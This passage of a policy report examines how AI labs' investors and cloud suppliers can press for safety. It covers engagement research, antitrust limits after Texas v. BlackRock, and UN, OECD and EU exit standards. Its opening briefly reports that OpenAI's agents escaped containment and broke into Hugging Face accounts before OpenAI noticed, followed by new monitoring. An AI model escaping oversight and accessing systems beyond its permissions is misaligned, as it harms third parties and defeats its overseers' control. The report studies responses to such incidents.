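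| 31 December | Warns that it will sell | Warns that it won't renew |

Hugging Face quickly demanded the agents' full execution traces, which record what they did step by step, and $100 million of compute. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). An investor could have supported the request for the traces without giving up much. The request for compute is more debatable, because $100 million seems a lot for a break-in that reached four accounts, though Hugging Face may have had larger costs than the number of accounts suggests.

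OpenAI did much of what the August requests would have covered. By 18 August it had paused some work in which its models could run code or use the internet, and isolated the rest more strictly. It had also put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. An investor that had publicly attacked OpenAI in early August would have been demanding things OpenAI was already doing.

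By September, backers had better grounds for complaint. OpenAI had published its own investigation, but Senator Josh Hawley said it had redacted many important details and called its handling of the test "reckless". Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had also investigated, but that their work was incomplete and limited in scope. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Backers could have asked OpenAI to let METR and Redwood finish and to show the safety committee the unredacted report. Showing it only to the committee would have kept security details from attackers and from backers that compete with OpenAI.

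OpenAI's biggest backers did act in public, but on a different issue. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft signed an open letter on 24 July urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed it later. The following Monday, Nvidia led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence. There was a safety argument for open models, because Hugging Face said it had detected the break-in only by using a Chinese open-weights model after a closed model refused to help. But Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent machines to them, so all three also had a commercial interest in these models.

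As far as is known, none of the three has publicly asked OpenAI to change its testing or finish the investigation. They may have asked in private, especially Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI to protect. If they did, the public can't tell whether OpenAI paused its work because its backers asked, because it was alarmed itself, or because it feared regulation.

### Exit, voice and believable threats

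In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that voice is more effective when exit is possible, because managers take a complaint more seriously if the person making it could go elsewhere.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even though lorries were taking its business. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, while public money protected the railway from the loss of revenue. Similarly, when a shareholder sells an AI lab's shares on the stock market, the lab loses a critic without losing any money.

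The example also shows that one backer's exit would help those who stay only if it harms the lab or makes the lab think that others will follow. A large investor that refuses to buy new shares and explains why gives the lab a reason to listen to the next investor with the same complaint. An investor that sells without an explanation looks as if it is taking its profit, which is why the OECD's suggestion to announce the reason for a sale is useful.

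A threat to leave doesn't work if the lab thinks it is a bluff. In the earlier safety clause example, the supplier threatens to hold back machines worth $900 million to the lab unless the lab finishes a test that would cost it $500 million. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 75% chance that the supplier is serious, and an 80% chance that a serious supplier would carry out its threat. If the lab refuses, it has a 60% chance of losing the machines and an expected loss of $540 million, so it should finish the test.

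Suppose the lab ignores the first deadline and the supplier does nothing. A bluffer always does nothing, while a serious supplier does nothing only one time in five, so the lab should lower its estimate that the supplier is serious from 75% to 37.5%. At the next deadline, the expected loss is only $270 million, and the lab should ignore that one too. If the supplier had imposed even a small penalty that a bluffer would never impose, the lab would know that the supplier was serious, and the expected loss would rise to $720 million.

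Backers should therefore set only deadlines they are willing to enforce, and start with penalties they can bear to impose. The lab also has to believe that the backer will stay if the lab complies. If Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to take its machines back either way, it has no reason to concede anything to keep them. SpaceXAI could make a safety request more effective by promising not to cancel for a year if Anthropic agrees.

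### How often engagement works

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, is the best-known study of engagement. It uses the private records of one large institutional investor, covering 2,152 engagements with 613 listed US companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor raised environmental, social and governance concerns and recorded whether each company did what it asked. About 18% of the engagements succeeded. Those that did took a year and a half on average, and two or three rounds of contact.

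In the year after the first contact, shares of companies where the engagement succeeded did about 7 percentage points better than shares of similar-sized companies. Unsuccessful engagements had no such effect. Success was more likely at companies that cared about their reputation and could afford the change. Cooperation with other investors also helped on environmental and social requests.

The study doesn't prove that the investor caused all of these changes. The investor chose which companies to approach, and some may have been about to change anyway. NBIM, which engages with many companies, acknowledged in its reply to ICGN that linking a particular outcome to an investor's engagement is complex. The gain in share prices is also hard to attribute to the investor, since companies may have been readier to agree when their business was already improving.

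The same economists later studied investors who worked together through PRI. *Coordinated engagements* found that well-organised joint engagement improved companies' sustainability performance and created value for shareholders, and it stresses the importance of credible leadership. A group of AI investors probably does better if one member with expertise and a large stake does most of the talking than if twenty members each send a letter.

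There is a little evidence about AI in particular. Since 2022, investors in a group called the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI have contacted 44 technology companies, most of which had no published AI principles. The OECD credits the group with helping to push 14 more companies to publish some, which brought the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark it used. This is encouraging, but publishing principles is easy, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave companies other reasons to do it.

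These results apply only in part to founder-controlled labs. The companies in the 2015 study were listed, and most had shareholders who could in principle vote out the board. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors can't do that, so the later steps of escalation are weaker for them. Share prices also rose after successful requests, which suggests that many of the requests were good for business. A request to delay a profitable model to protect the public is different, because the shareholders pay for it and other people get most of the benefit.

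On the other hand, AI labs care a lot about their reputation, since they compete for customers and for staff who could easily work elsewhere. They can also afford most safety measures. A backer that asks a lab to report incidents or let outsiders test a model might well succeed more than 18% of the time. A request to give up a generation of models probably has a close to zero chance of success unless the founders already agree.

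The delay is a bigger problem than the success rate. An engagement that takes a year and a half would outlast several generations of models. Incidents move much faster, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed that they had escaped. Letters and meetings can change how a lab runs its next test, but during an incident only someone who can isolate the machines can help. That is usually the lab or its compute supplier, and the two need to agree beforehand on when the supplier may step in.

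## Acting together under antitrust and anti-ESG law

Joint engagement would add more to many backers' leverage than any other escalation step, but it also carries the most legal risk. Suppose a lab can choose among three cloud suppliers, and one insists on a safety test that would cost the lab $500 million in delay. The lab can get the machines from another supplier for an extra $100 million, so it switches. If all three insist, waiting for a fourth supplier to build the capacity might cost the lab billions, so it finishes the test.

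The three companies could use the same method for a worse purpose, such as agreeing to charge an extra $500 million for the machines. The lab would have to pay, and its customers would bear some of the cost. Competition law (antitrust in the US) exists to prevent such agreements. An agreement about safety looks much the same to a regulator, because in both cases companies that should compete have removed a customer's alternatives.

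### The legal concepts

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can exist without a signature or even a conversation. Companies that separately reach the same decision haven't agreed to anything, but a court may infer an agreement if they behaved alike and other circumstances, called plus factors, point to one. Plus factors include a shared motive and actions that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price fixing, and judge most others by their effect on competition, under the rule of reason.

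A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, and a good cause is no defence. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was automatically illegal, without asking whether better-paid lawyers would have served defendants better. An engineers' society lost a similar argument in 1978. It had banned competitive bidding because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. Backers who acted together because they thought the race between AI labs was dangerous would be making much the same claim.

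Competitors can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information, such as future prices or production plans, even if they never agree on what to charge. The exchange can happen through an investor or supplier they share.

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, companies may jointly lobby the government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The doctrine does not protect economic pressure that goes with the lobbying, so the Washington lawyers lost even though they wanted the city to change its own rates.

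Fund managers also have a fiduciary duty, separate from competition law, to act loyally and carefully in their clients' interest. This limits what they can ask for, jointly or alone. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty to employees in its retirement plan by letting BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence how it ran the plan. He later awarded no damages, because the employees hadn't proved a loss. A fund manager that asks an AI lab to delay a model should therefore be able to explain how this helps its clients, for example because an accident would reduce the value of the lab's shares or of their other holdings.

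### The case against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard

The most important recent test of investors acting together is the lawsuit that Texas and ten other states filed against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024. Two more states joined in January 2025. The three fund managers together manage more than $26 trillion, according to Fidelity's *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. The states allege that they agreed to use their shares in nine listed coal producers to cut coal output, and that this raised Americans' electricity bills.

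The alleged agreement falls under the Sherman Act. The states also rely on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. Section 7 exempts people who hold shares only as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition, and index funds depend on that exemption.

In seven of the nine producers, the three managers together held between 25% and 34% of the shares. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) in 2021. Its members aimed to reach net zero emissions by 2050 across everything they owned. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, which presses large emitters to cut emissions. Both voted against directors of coal companies over poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard held talks with at least four of the companies.

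Between 2019 and 2022 the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5%, while listed producers' output fell by 19.2%. In the South Powder River Basin, a large coal region in Wyoming, the price rose by 21.2% and listed companies' output fell by 18.2%, but privately held companies' output rose by 6.1%. The difference between listed and private companies is the states' best evidence, because both faced the same market, but it's still far from proof. The managers point out that coal output had been falling for decades, and that it rose if the comparison starts in 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand. They also say the complaint contains no example of them telling a coal company to produce less. Private and listed mines may differ in other ways too, such as how much cash their owners want to take out.

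In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice supported the states by filing a statement of interest, which is a brief from the government in a case to which it isn't a party. According to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC file statement of interest over antitrust safe harbors* (2025), the agencies said that the exemption protects most index investing and helpful advocacy on corporate governance. They objected to investors who hold shares in competing companies and discourage those companies from competing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presented the brief as part of the administration's mission to protect coal. This suggests that another administration might not have filed it, though state attorneys general can sue under any administration.

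### What the judge decided

Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the case go ahead on 1 August 2025. He had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) shows what conduct could be illegal if the states prove it happened.

Kernodle called the evidence of an agreement "a close call". The states had no direct evidence, and he held that signing a public climate pledge isn't necessarily a promise to the other signatories. He inferred a possible agreement from the managers' similar behaviour and from plus factors, including their shared moral concern about climate change. This reasoning is a problem for investors who worry about AI, because the more openly a group of them says that labs are endangering the public, the easier it becomes for a court to find a common motive.

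He also held that talking to managers and voting can count as using shares to reduce competition, even if the investor does not control the company. He cited a 1957 case in which the Supreme Court found that DuPont's 23% stake in General Motors gave it enough influence to break the law. The disclosures were a separate problem, because coal companies that published their planned production could work out one another's future output.

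However, Kernodle rejected the states' request to treat the alleged agreement as automatically illegal. He applied the rule of reason because joint pressure by investors on companies in another industry was new, so the states will have to prove that the agreement harmed competition.

Hanawalt and Fitch (2026), in *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, argue that the complaint confuses emissions with output. A company can reach net zero by buying offsets while it mines as much coal as before. Nobody buys emissions, so in their view a limit on them restrains a harmful by-product rather than the supply of a good. They also found that NZAM gave its members five ways to deal with coal, only one of which was to end support for new mines. These arguments are a strong defense of net-zero pledges in general but a weaker one for coal companies, because Climate Action 100+ itself wrote that net zero means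 coal production "declines towards zero".

The states may also struggle to prove that the managers caused the price rise. In September 2026 a court dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of raising prices by colluding to delay the move to clean energy. According to *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026), the court wasn't convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused customers to overpay. The ruling doesn't bind Kernodle, but he will face a similar question if the Texas case goes to trial.

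### Vanguard's settlement and the remaining defendants

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied any wrongdoing. The money matters little to a company of its size, but its promises for the next five years matter more. According to the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), in the Missouri Attorney General's copy, Vanguard will not:

- direct or try to direct a company's strategy or operations
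- nominate directors or file shareholder proposals
- sell shares, or threaten to, in order to make a company do something
- belong to PRI, NZAM, Ceres (a climate and sustainability network) or Climate Action 100+.

At the start of each meeting, it must tell the company that it does not intend to influence strategy. It may still vote and discuss governance, including how the board oversees risk.

These promises cover US-based public companies that Vanguard's own US funds hold, so they apply to Anthropic once one of those funds buys its shares. Until February 2031, Vanguard can ask Anthropic's directors how they oversee the risk of a dangerous model, but it can't ask them to delay one, and it can't use the last steps of escalation. OpenAI isn't covered while it remains private.

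Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) argues that the terms mostly restate what fund managers already do. That's fair for an index fund, which usually can't sell a company that stays in its index. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) calls the promise not to use divestment, or the threat of it, the most notable term. If other managers accept the same terms, US funds will have ruled out using divestment, which the OECD recommends to AI investors as a last resort.

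BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to remove many of the claims, arguing that electricity buyers are too far removed from coal sales, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April, in the last filing that the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* lists. No court had decided by then whether the states' allegations are true.

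### Retreat from climate groups, and two further kinds of pressure

The fund managers left the climate groups before any ruling. Vanguard withdrew from NZAM in December 2022, and State Street left Climate Action 100+ in February 2024. BlackRock left NZAM in January 2025, and days later the initiative suspended its activities. Some of these departures came before the lawsuit, so it can't have caused them, though Republican officials had been threatening action for years before those departures too. Leaving didn't end the legal risk. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that the states argued the managers' holdings remained a threat after they had formally left Climate Action 100+.

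Securities rules added to the pressure. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report its holding to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Passive investors can file a short form, Schedule 13G, but those who may influence control of the company must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. On 11 February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor could lose the short form by telling a company, even implicitly, that its votes for directors depended on the company following its recommendations. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant. Investors can still explain their views and how these inform their votes, and keep the short form.

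The 5% threshold also matters to investors who act together. Two funds with 3% each count as a single holder of 6% if they agree on how to vote or when to sell. Talking to each other or meeting a company's managers together generally doesn't make them a group. At Anthropic, outside shareholders can't normally decide who sits on the board, so the rules take little power away from them, but a large index manager would probably be as cautious there as elsewhere.

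Several states have passed laws against ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance criteria into account. A 2021 Texas law banned state bodies from contracting with companies that the state considers to be boycotting fossil fuels. Texas put BlackRock on its blacklist and removed it in 2025. Bernd (2026) reports in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* that BlackRock has since given $30 million to train 12,000 Texans in the electrical trades and invested in data centres and the gas plants that power them. Florida passed a broader law in 2023 that requires managers of state money to consider only financial factors. Laws like Florida's could affect an AI safety campaign, since a state pension fund would have to defend a request for more testing on financial grounds, which is easier if the test prevents an expensive failure than if it mainly protects people outside the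 company.

### Guidance in the EU and the UK

European authorities are much more willing to say what competitors may do together. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a chapter on sustainability agreements and count human rights among the aims of sustainability. A shared standard is unlikely to break the law if anyone can join, nobody has to, members remain free to do more, and they exchange no more sensitive information than they need. It must also either not raise prices significantly or cover no more than 20% of the market. The largest cloud companies together far exceed that share, so their common safety standard would have to avoid raising prices significantly or win a separate exemption.

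That exemption requires customers to get a fair share of the benefits. This is normally hard to show when a measure protects people who don't buy the product. But a lab's customers would be among the victims of a serious AI accident, and the largest labs have hundreds of millions of users, so this could be easier to show for AI than for most industries.

The UK's CMA published its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. Under it, when the CMA assesses an agreement that fights climate change, it counts benefits to all UK consumers rather than only to those who buy the product. The same approach would suit AI safety agreements well, but the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so a UK backer that wanted this treatment for a safety standard would have to persuade the CMA to extend it.

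Breed, Fleury and colleagues expect tension when an agreement crosses borders (*FTC and DOJ support Republican State Attorneys General*). That tension would affect almost any agreement among AI backers, because a clause that is lawful in the EU would also bind American companies that US states can sue.

### Five joint actions, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on backers that acted jointly to make an AI lab safer. The ranking below applies general US rules.

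| Joint action | Legal risk | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a government to regulate | Lowest | Whether the request is genuine and comes without economic threats |
| Write to labs asking for outside evaluations | Low | Whether the backers also agree on votes or penalties |
| Publish a model safety clause | Low to moderate | Whether each backer is free not to use it |
| Refuse to fund a lab | High | Whether the funds are partners in one deal or competitors |
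| Refuse to sell compute to a lab | Highest | Whether the suppliers control most of the market |

Companies can safely ask for regulation together, even if it would benefit them. Amazon and Microsoft could ask Congress to require tests of every frontier model, although the cost would fall hardest on small labs. An agreement with a regulator is less clearly safe. According to Mondaq's *The Texas v. BlackRock ESG Case*, the Department of Justice investigated four carmakers in 2019 after they voluntarily agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards, then closed the case in 2020 without suing.

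A joint letter asking labs to allow outside testing of their models doesn't limit anyone's output, but it becomes riskier if the signatories then act alike. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that the Texas court relied on fund managers joining the same groups, making similar public commitments, meeting the same companies and voting alike on disclosure. A careful letter would leave each signatory to decide alone what to do if a lab refuses. It would also ask for the results of finished tests rather than the dates of future releases, because a backer that knows two labs' release dates could help each plan around the other.

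A model clause resembles an industry standard. Kernodle discussed an older case about a trade association that licensed its logo for good-quality products. The association had done nothing wrong, because manufacturers could still sell products without the logo. A published clause that any backer may copy, change or ignore should be similarly safe. The risk rises if the backers promise each other to use it in every contract, or if cloud companies that own AI labs write tests that only labs as large as theirs can afford. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 against steel conduit makers that had packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code.

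Funds that invest in the same round have to agree on its terms, so it isn't suspicious for them all to insist on the same safety condition. It's different if funds that would otherwise compete for a lab's shares promise each other not to invest until the lab changes. This is closer to an ordinary boycott than the coal case was, because the funds would be restricting their own dealings rather than pressing companies in another industry.

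Cloud companies that agreed to cut off a lab would face the greatest legal risk. Courts are most likely to condemn a boycott automatically when its members have market power or control something the target can't do without. Cloud companies have market power, and they control the compute that labs need. Google and Microsoft also develop models that compete with the lab's, so a judge would wonder whether safety was their real reason. Even if it was, that might not help them after the 1978 ruling against the engineers.

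A cloud company can still refuse to deal with a lab if it decides alone and its contracts allow it. If Amazon published its safety terms and Microsoft later adopted similar ones for its own reasons, they wouldn't have agreed to anything. Each should keep records of how it decided, and their executives shouldn't discuss the terms with each other beforehand. Companies that want to act together can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue over their plan. The letter wouldn't stop a state from suing.

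### Backers with stakes in competing labs

Many backers already have ties to more than one lab. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns its own lab and a stake in Anthropic. In April 2024 the CMA described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies.

Owning stakes in competing labs changes a backer's incentives. Suppose a backer owns 15% of Lab A and 10% of Lab B, and Lab A delays a model by a month to finish a safety test. Lab A loses $500 million, and Lab B gains $300 million because some customers switch to it. The backer loses $75 million on its first holding and gains $30 million on its second, so the delay costs it $45 million instead of $75 million. It should be more willing to support caution than an investor that owns only Lab A. It should also be more willing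 to support high prices, since some of the customers Lab A drives away go to Lab B. This is the theory of harm behind the Texas case, and it is why regulators aren't reassured when an investor owns stakes across the whole industry.

Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares are less of a concern than ordinary shares because they carry almost no votes. But the Clayton Act covers influence "by voting or otherwise", and a compute supplier has many other ways to influence a lab. When the CMA reviewed individual partnerships, it considered the backer's influence over one lab and did not examine what happens when the same backer can influence two.

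Cloud partners' access to some of a lab's confidential data is probably the more immediate problem. A supplier that served both OpenAI and Anthropic could learn how much compute each was about to use, and so roughly when each would train its next model. If it asked both for a pause at the same time, a court might see it as the organiser of an agreement between them. It could reduce this risk by using a separate team for each lab.

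### Whether the rules protect people or block restraint

The states say they are protecting people who never asked their fund manager to fight climate change. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall said the settlement ensures that Vanguard won't sacrifice profits to "environmental ideology" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). They have a point. Most people with an index fund haven't been asked what they think about coal, or about AI, and a handful of managers with a quarter of an industry's shares shouldn't be able to set policy for it in private. Hanawalt and Fitch reject most of the lawsuit but accept that climate alliances of this size raise a real question of unaccountable private government.

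But the states' arguments conflict. In their lawsuit, they say the managers made higher returns by holding back coal, while Marshall says the managers were giving up profits. Either claim could be true of some investment, but both can't be true of the same coal shares.

The opposite complaint is that the rules stop companies from sharing the cost of doing the right thing, such as an order lost over a safety test. The OECD advises AI companies and their suppliers to join initiatives that develop shared safety standards, but a cautious American lawyer might advise them to stay out. Much of the damage comes from this caution rather than from the law itself. Letters, voluntary standards and lobbying are still lawful, and no court had found the climate groups illegal when the managers left them.

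The strongest argument for the strict rules is that backers could easily misuse an exception for safety. Google might sincerely believe that Anthropic's next model is dangerous, but it would also make money if the model came out late. A court, and perhaps Google itself, can't easily separate the two motives. When Kernodle heard that fund managers might need special treatment, he answered that Congress should decide. Congress should also decide whether AI needs an exception. A law could let suppliers jointly refuse compute for a model that has failed a test, provided that a public body, rather than the suppliers, sets the test and judges the result.

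## When the standards say to leave, and how

Each backer can stop dealing with a lab if it makes that decision independently and its contracts allow it. The main test for the decision is in the commentary to Principle 19 of the Guiding Principles. It applies to companies that are directly linked to a harm but did not cause or contribute to it, since a company that causes or contributes to a harm has to stop doing so whether or not it ends the relationship.

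### The exit test

The United Nations commentary lists the company's leverage, how crucial the relationship is to the company, how severe the harm is, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. A backer could work through these in the following order:

1. Use whatever leverage it has over the lab. If the lab changes, the backer can stay.
2. If it has too little leverage, try to get more.
3. If that fails, assess what harm it would do by leaving.
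4. Ask whether the relationship is crucial. If it isn't, consider leaving. If it is, decide how long the severity of the harm allows it to wait.

The more complicated the case, the stronger the reason to get independent expert advice.

In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), an interpretive guide written with Ruggie's involvement, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) set out the same test as a grid:

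| | The company has leverage | The company lacks leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial relationship | Try to reduce the harm. If that fails, do what a company without leverage would do. | Seek more leverage. If that fails, consider leaving, or be able to show what it has tried. |
| Other relationship | Try to reduce the harm. If that fails, take steps to leave. | Look for reasonable ways to gain leverage. If none works, consider leaving. |

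The strictest instruction is for a company that has leverage, fails to get a change, and doesn't need the relationship. It should take steps to leave, while other companies need only consider leaving. Asking more of the company with more influence makes sense because it has made a serious attempt and learned that the other party won't change.

### When a relationship is crucial

According to the commentary, a relationship could be crucial if it provides a product or service that is essential to the company's business and has no reasonable alternative source. A phone maker that can get an essential part from only one factory has this kind of relationship. Most backers of AI labs don't, because they mainly get money from a lab.

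On a strict reading, a cloud company can't call a lab crucial just because the lab is its biggest customer. The commentary's wording also allows a broader reading, in which a lab is crucial if the company would go bankrupt without its payments. The strict reading creates better incentives, because under the broader one a company could gain more time by becoming more dependent on a careless lab.

Even when a relationship is crucial, the company has only a little more time. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave.

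### What a company that stays must be able to show

A company that stays should be able to show, for as long as the harm continues, that it is still working to reduce it. It should also be prepared to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences of the connection. A cloud company that stays because leaving would be expensive can still fairly be criticized.

The record should show what the backer asked for and when, what the lab did, whom the backer consulted, and when it will review its decision. Under Principle 21, companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally on how they deal with it, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether their response is adequate. They can leave out legitimate commercial secrets and anything that would endanger people. For example, a cloud company could report that it had asked a lab to allow outside testing of three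 models, that the lab had agreed for two, and that the cloud company would decide in June whether to deliver more machines. Many contracts would forbid even this, so before signing, a backer should negotiate the right to publish such a statement.

The test for starting a relationship is stricter than the test for continuing one. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* advises a company against taking on a partner with a record of abuse if the company doubts it could prevent further abuse. The same reasoning applies to a new funding round or a large new order of compute, because each is a fresh decision even if it isn't quite a new relationship. A fund could therefore reasonably keep its existing shares in a lab while refusing to buy new ones.

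### Where later guidance differs

The OECD's 2023 guidelines for multinational companies also treat leaving as a last resort, but allow it if attempts to reduce the harm have failed, the company thinks reducing it isn't feasible, or the harm is severe enough. A company can therefore leave over severe harm without first trying to use leverage, whereas in the Principle 19 commentary severity mainly shortens the time that a company in a crucial relationship can wait. The OECD also thinks that staying is often better if the company can show improvement or a realistic prospect of it. Two backers of the same lab could rely on different parts of this advice, one to leave immediately and the other to stay for another year.

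In its 2026 guidance on AI, the OECD warns that leaving may be impossible. Only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI or make advanced chips, and many businesses can't do without them. A company that can't leave should report the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier, and revisit its decision when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying and how it is using its leverage.

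This advice suits a bank that has built its customer service around one lab's model better than it suits the lab's backers. Investors can usually sell listed shares, and chip makers can sell to someone else while chips are scarce. A cloud company that has put a lab's models into its own software is in a position closer to the bank's. The OECD acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands what leaving would involve in AI, so a claim that leaving is impossible is worth checking every year or so.

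OHCHR's *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), which covers companies in countries with war, repression or weak laws, warns that a company that leaves under public pressure may improve its reputation without helping the people affected. UNEP Finance Initiative's *Responsible exit considerations* (2024) picks out the parts of the OHCHR paper that matter most to banks and investors. Before leaving, a financier should check that it has given the company enough time to fix the problem, with tighter deadlines for severe or continuing harm. It should also ask whether the company would care less about the problem, or be less able to deal with it, once the financier had gone.

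Under the UN Development Programme's 2022 guide for businesses in conflict areas, businesses should also consider whether leaving would worsen the conflict and whether it would do more harm than good. This would matter to a backer of a lab that supplies an army at war.

The Ethical Trading Initiative's *Responsible Disengagement* is the most practical of these guides and in some ways the most demanding. The initiative is an alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, and it focuses mostly on factories and farms. The guide asks a company to consider the leverage it already has and what more it could gain alone, through another organisation, or by acting jointly. If none of these would reduce the harm enough, the company should end the relationship, provided it can do so responsibly. That is firmer than the commentary's advice to consider ending it.

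The Ethical Trading Initiative also applies its advice to companies that leave for ordinary commercial reasons or cut their orders sharply without leaving. A cloud company that takes back its machines to use for its own models should therefore think about who would be hurt, just as it should if it were leaving over safety.

The initiative also claims, less convincingly, that a national contract law restricting exit can't be a reason to stay connected to severe harm. A cloud company that breaks a ten-year contract may owe billions in damages, and following voluntary guidance won't excuse it in court. The sensible interpretation is that the company should look for a lawful way out, such as declining to renew, and be willing to pay for a faster one if the harm is grave enough.

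B4Ukraine's *Redefining 'Responsible Exit' in the Context of the Crime of Aggression* puts much more weight on speed. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, wants companies to work to a time limit and give priority to preventing the most severe harm. It has contacted more than 250 companies that still operate in Russia. Many companies that stayed after the 2022 invasion argued that leaving would hurt their staff or customers, but the coalition found that most hadn't done enough due diligence to support this. The coalition campaigns to get companies out of Russia, so it isn't a neutral judge of their reasons for staying. Still, a backer of an AI lab could easily make the same excuse by pointing to customers who depend on the lab.

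The coalition also argues that a company should consider people beyond its own staff, suppliers and neighbours. For companies in Russia, that means civilians in Ukraine. For a lab's backer, it would mean people who have never used the lab's models but could be harmed by an accident or an attack that the models made possible.

### The EU rule on suspension

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns some of this guidance into law, but the EU weakened it in February 2026. The 2024 version required companies to end a relationship as a last resort if they couldn't prevent or stop a severe harm connected with it. The amended version drops that duty, but a company must still avoid new or extended dealings with the partner over the activities concerned, and may have to suspend existing ones if the law governing the contract allows it. It doesn't face penalties merely for staying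 while it can reasonably expect its plan to address the harm to work. Before suspending dealings, it must check that doing so wouldn't cause manifestly more harm than the problem itself, and then give reasonable notice.

These duties will apply from July 2029, and only to very large companies. EU companies are covered if they have more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. The directive doesn't require investors to check the companies they invest in, and it covers few customers. A cloud company therefore probably wouldn't have to suspend a lab that only rents its machines. If the cloud company also resells the lab's models, the lab is one of its suppliers, and the directive probably applies to that part of the business.

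Removing the duty to leave makes the directive less of a threat to a careless lab. It also brings the law closer to the advice for companies that can't easily leave, since a company that suspends a relationship keeps some leverage and can resume the relationship later.

### The steps of a responsible exit

A company can leave for good reasons and still do harm by leaving badly. Development banks, for example, have traditionally checked for social harm when they enter a project and treated their exit as a financial matter, according to an OHCHR study that B4Ukraine summarises. The fund and the cloud company in this table have both decided to leave a lab:

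| Step | A fund | A cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Asks safety experts and other investors what its departure would change | Asks the lab, its main customers and safety experts who would lose an essential service |
| Give notice | Tells the lab why it intends to sell, and gives it a last chance to respond | Sets a schedule for reducing capacity |
| Vet the buyer | Checks the buyer's record and plans, if it can choose the buyer | Checks any company that takes over the contract or the machines |
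| Protect data | Keeps the lab's confidential information from the buyer | Returns customer data and model weights securely, then deletes its copies |
| Support remedy | Keeps its promises to help people already harmed | Preserves records that victims or investigators may need |
| Explain publicly | States what it asked for and why it left | Does the same, without revealing security flaws |

As in ordinary due diligence, independent experts and consumer groups can stand in for the people a lab's models put at risk. The company should also involve its own human rights or safety staff early. The Ethical Trading Initiative found that managers and commercial teams often make the decision and consult these staff only once the exit is under way or even finished.

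Companies often hesitate to give early notice because they fear the supplier will lose interest in the work or leave first. A lab given notice might likewise move its most profitable models to another cloud and neglect the safety plan. But notice also gives the lab a chance to fix the problem before the decision is final, and gives its customers time to prepare. The Ethical Trading Initiative recommends a longer notice period when the departing company takes a larger share of the supplier's output. By the same logic, a cloud company that provides half of a lab's compute should give much more notice than one that provides 2%, unless the danger is immediate.

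Vetting the buyer matters because an exit can hand the asset to someone worse. UNEP Finance Initiative suggests looking for relevant experience, a good record on social and environmental issues, and a plausible plan for meeting the main human rights requirements. The seller can also write obligations into the sale contract, which for a stake in a lab could include a promise to support outside safety testing and to require the same of the next buyer. B4Ukraine warns against cheap sales that transfer value or technology to abusive owners. Backers in a hurry to exit are especially likely to accept such a sale.

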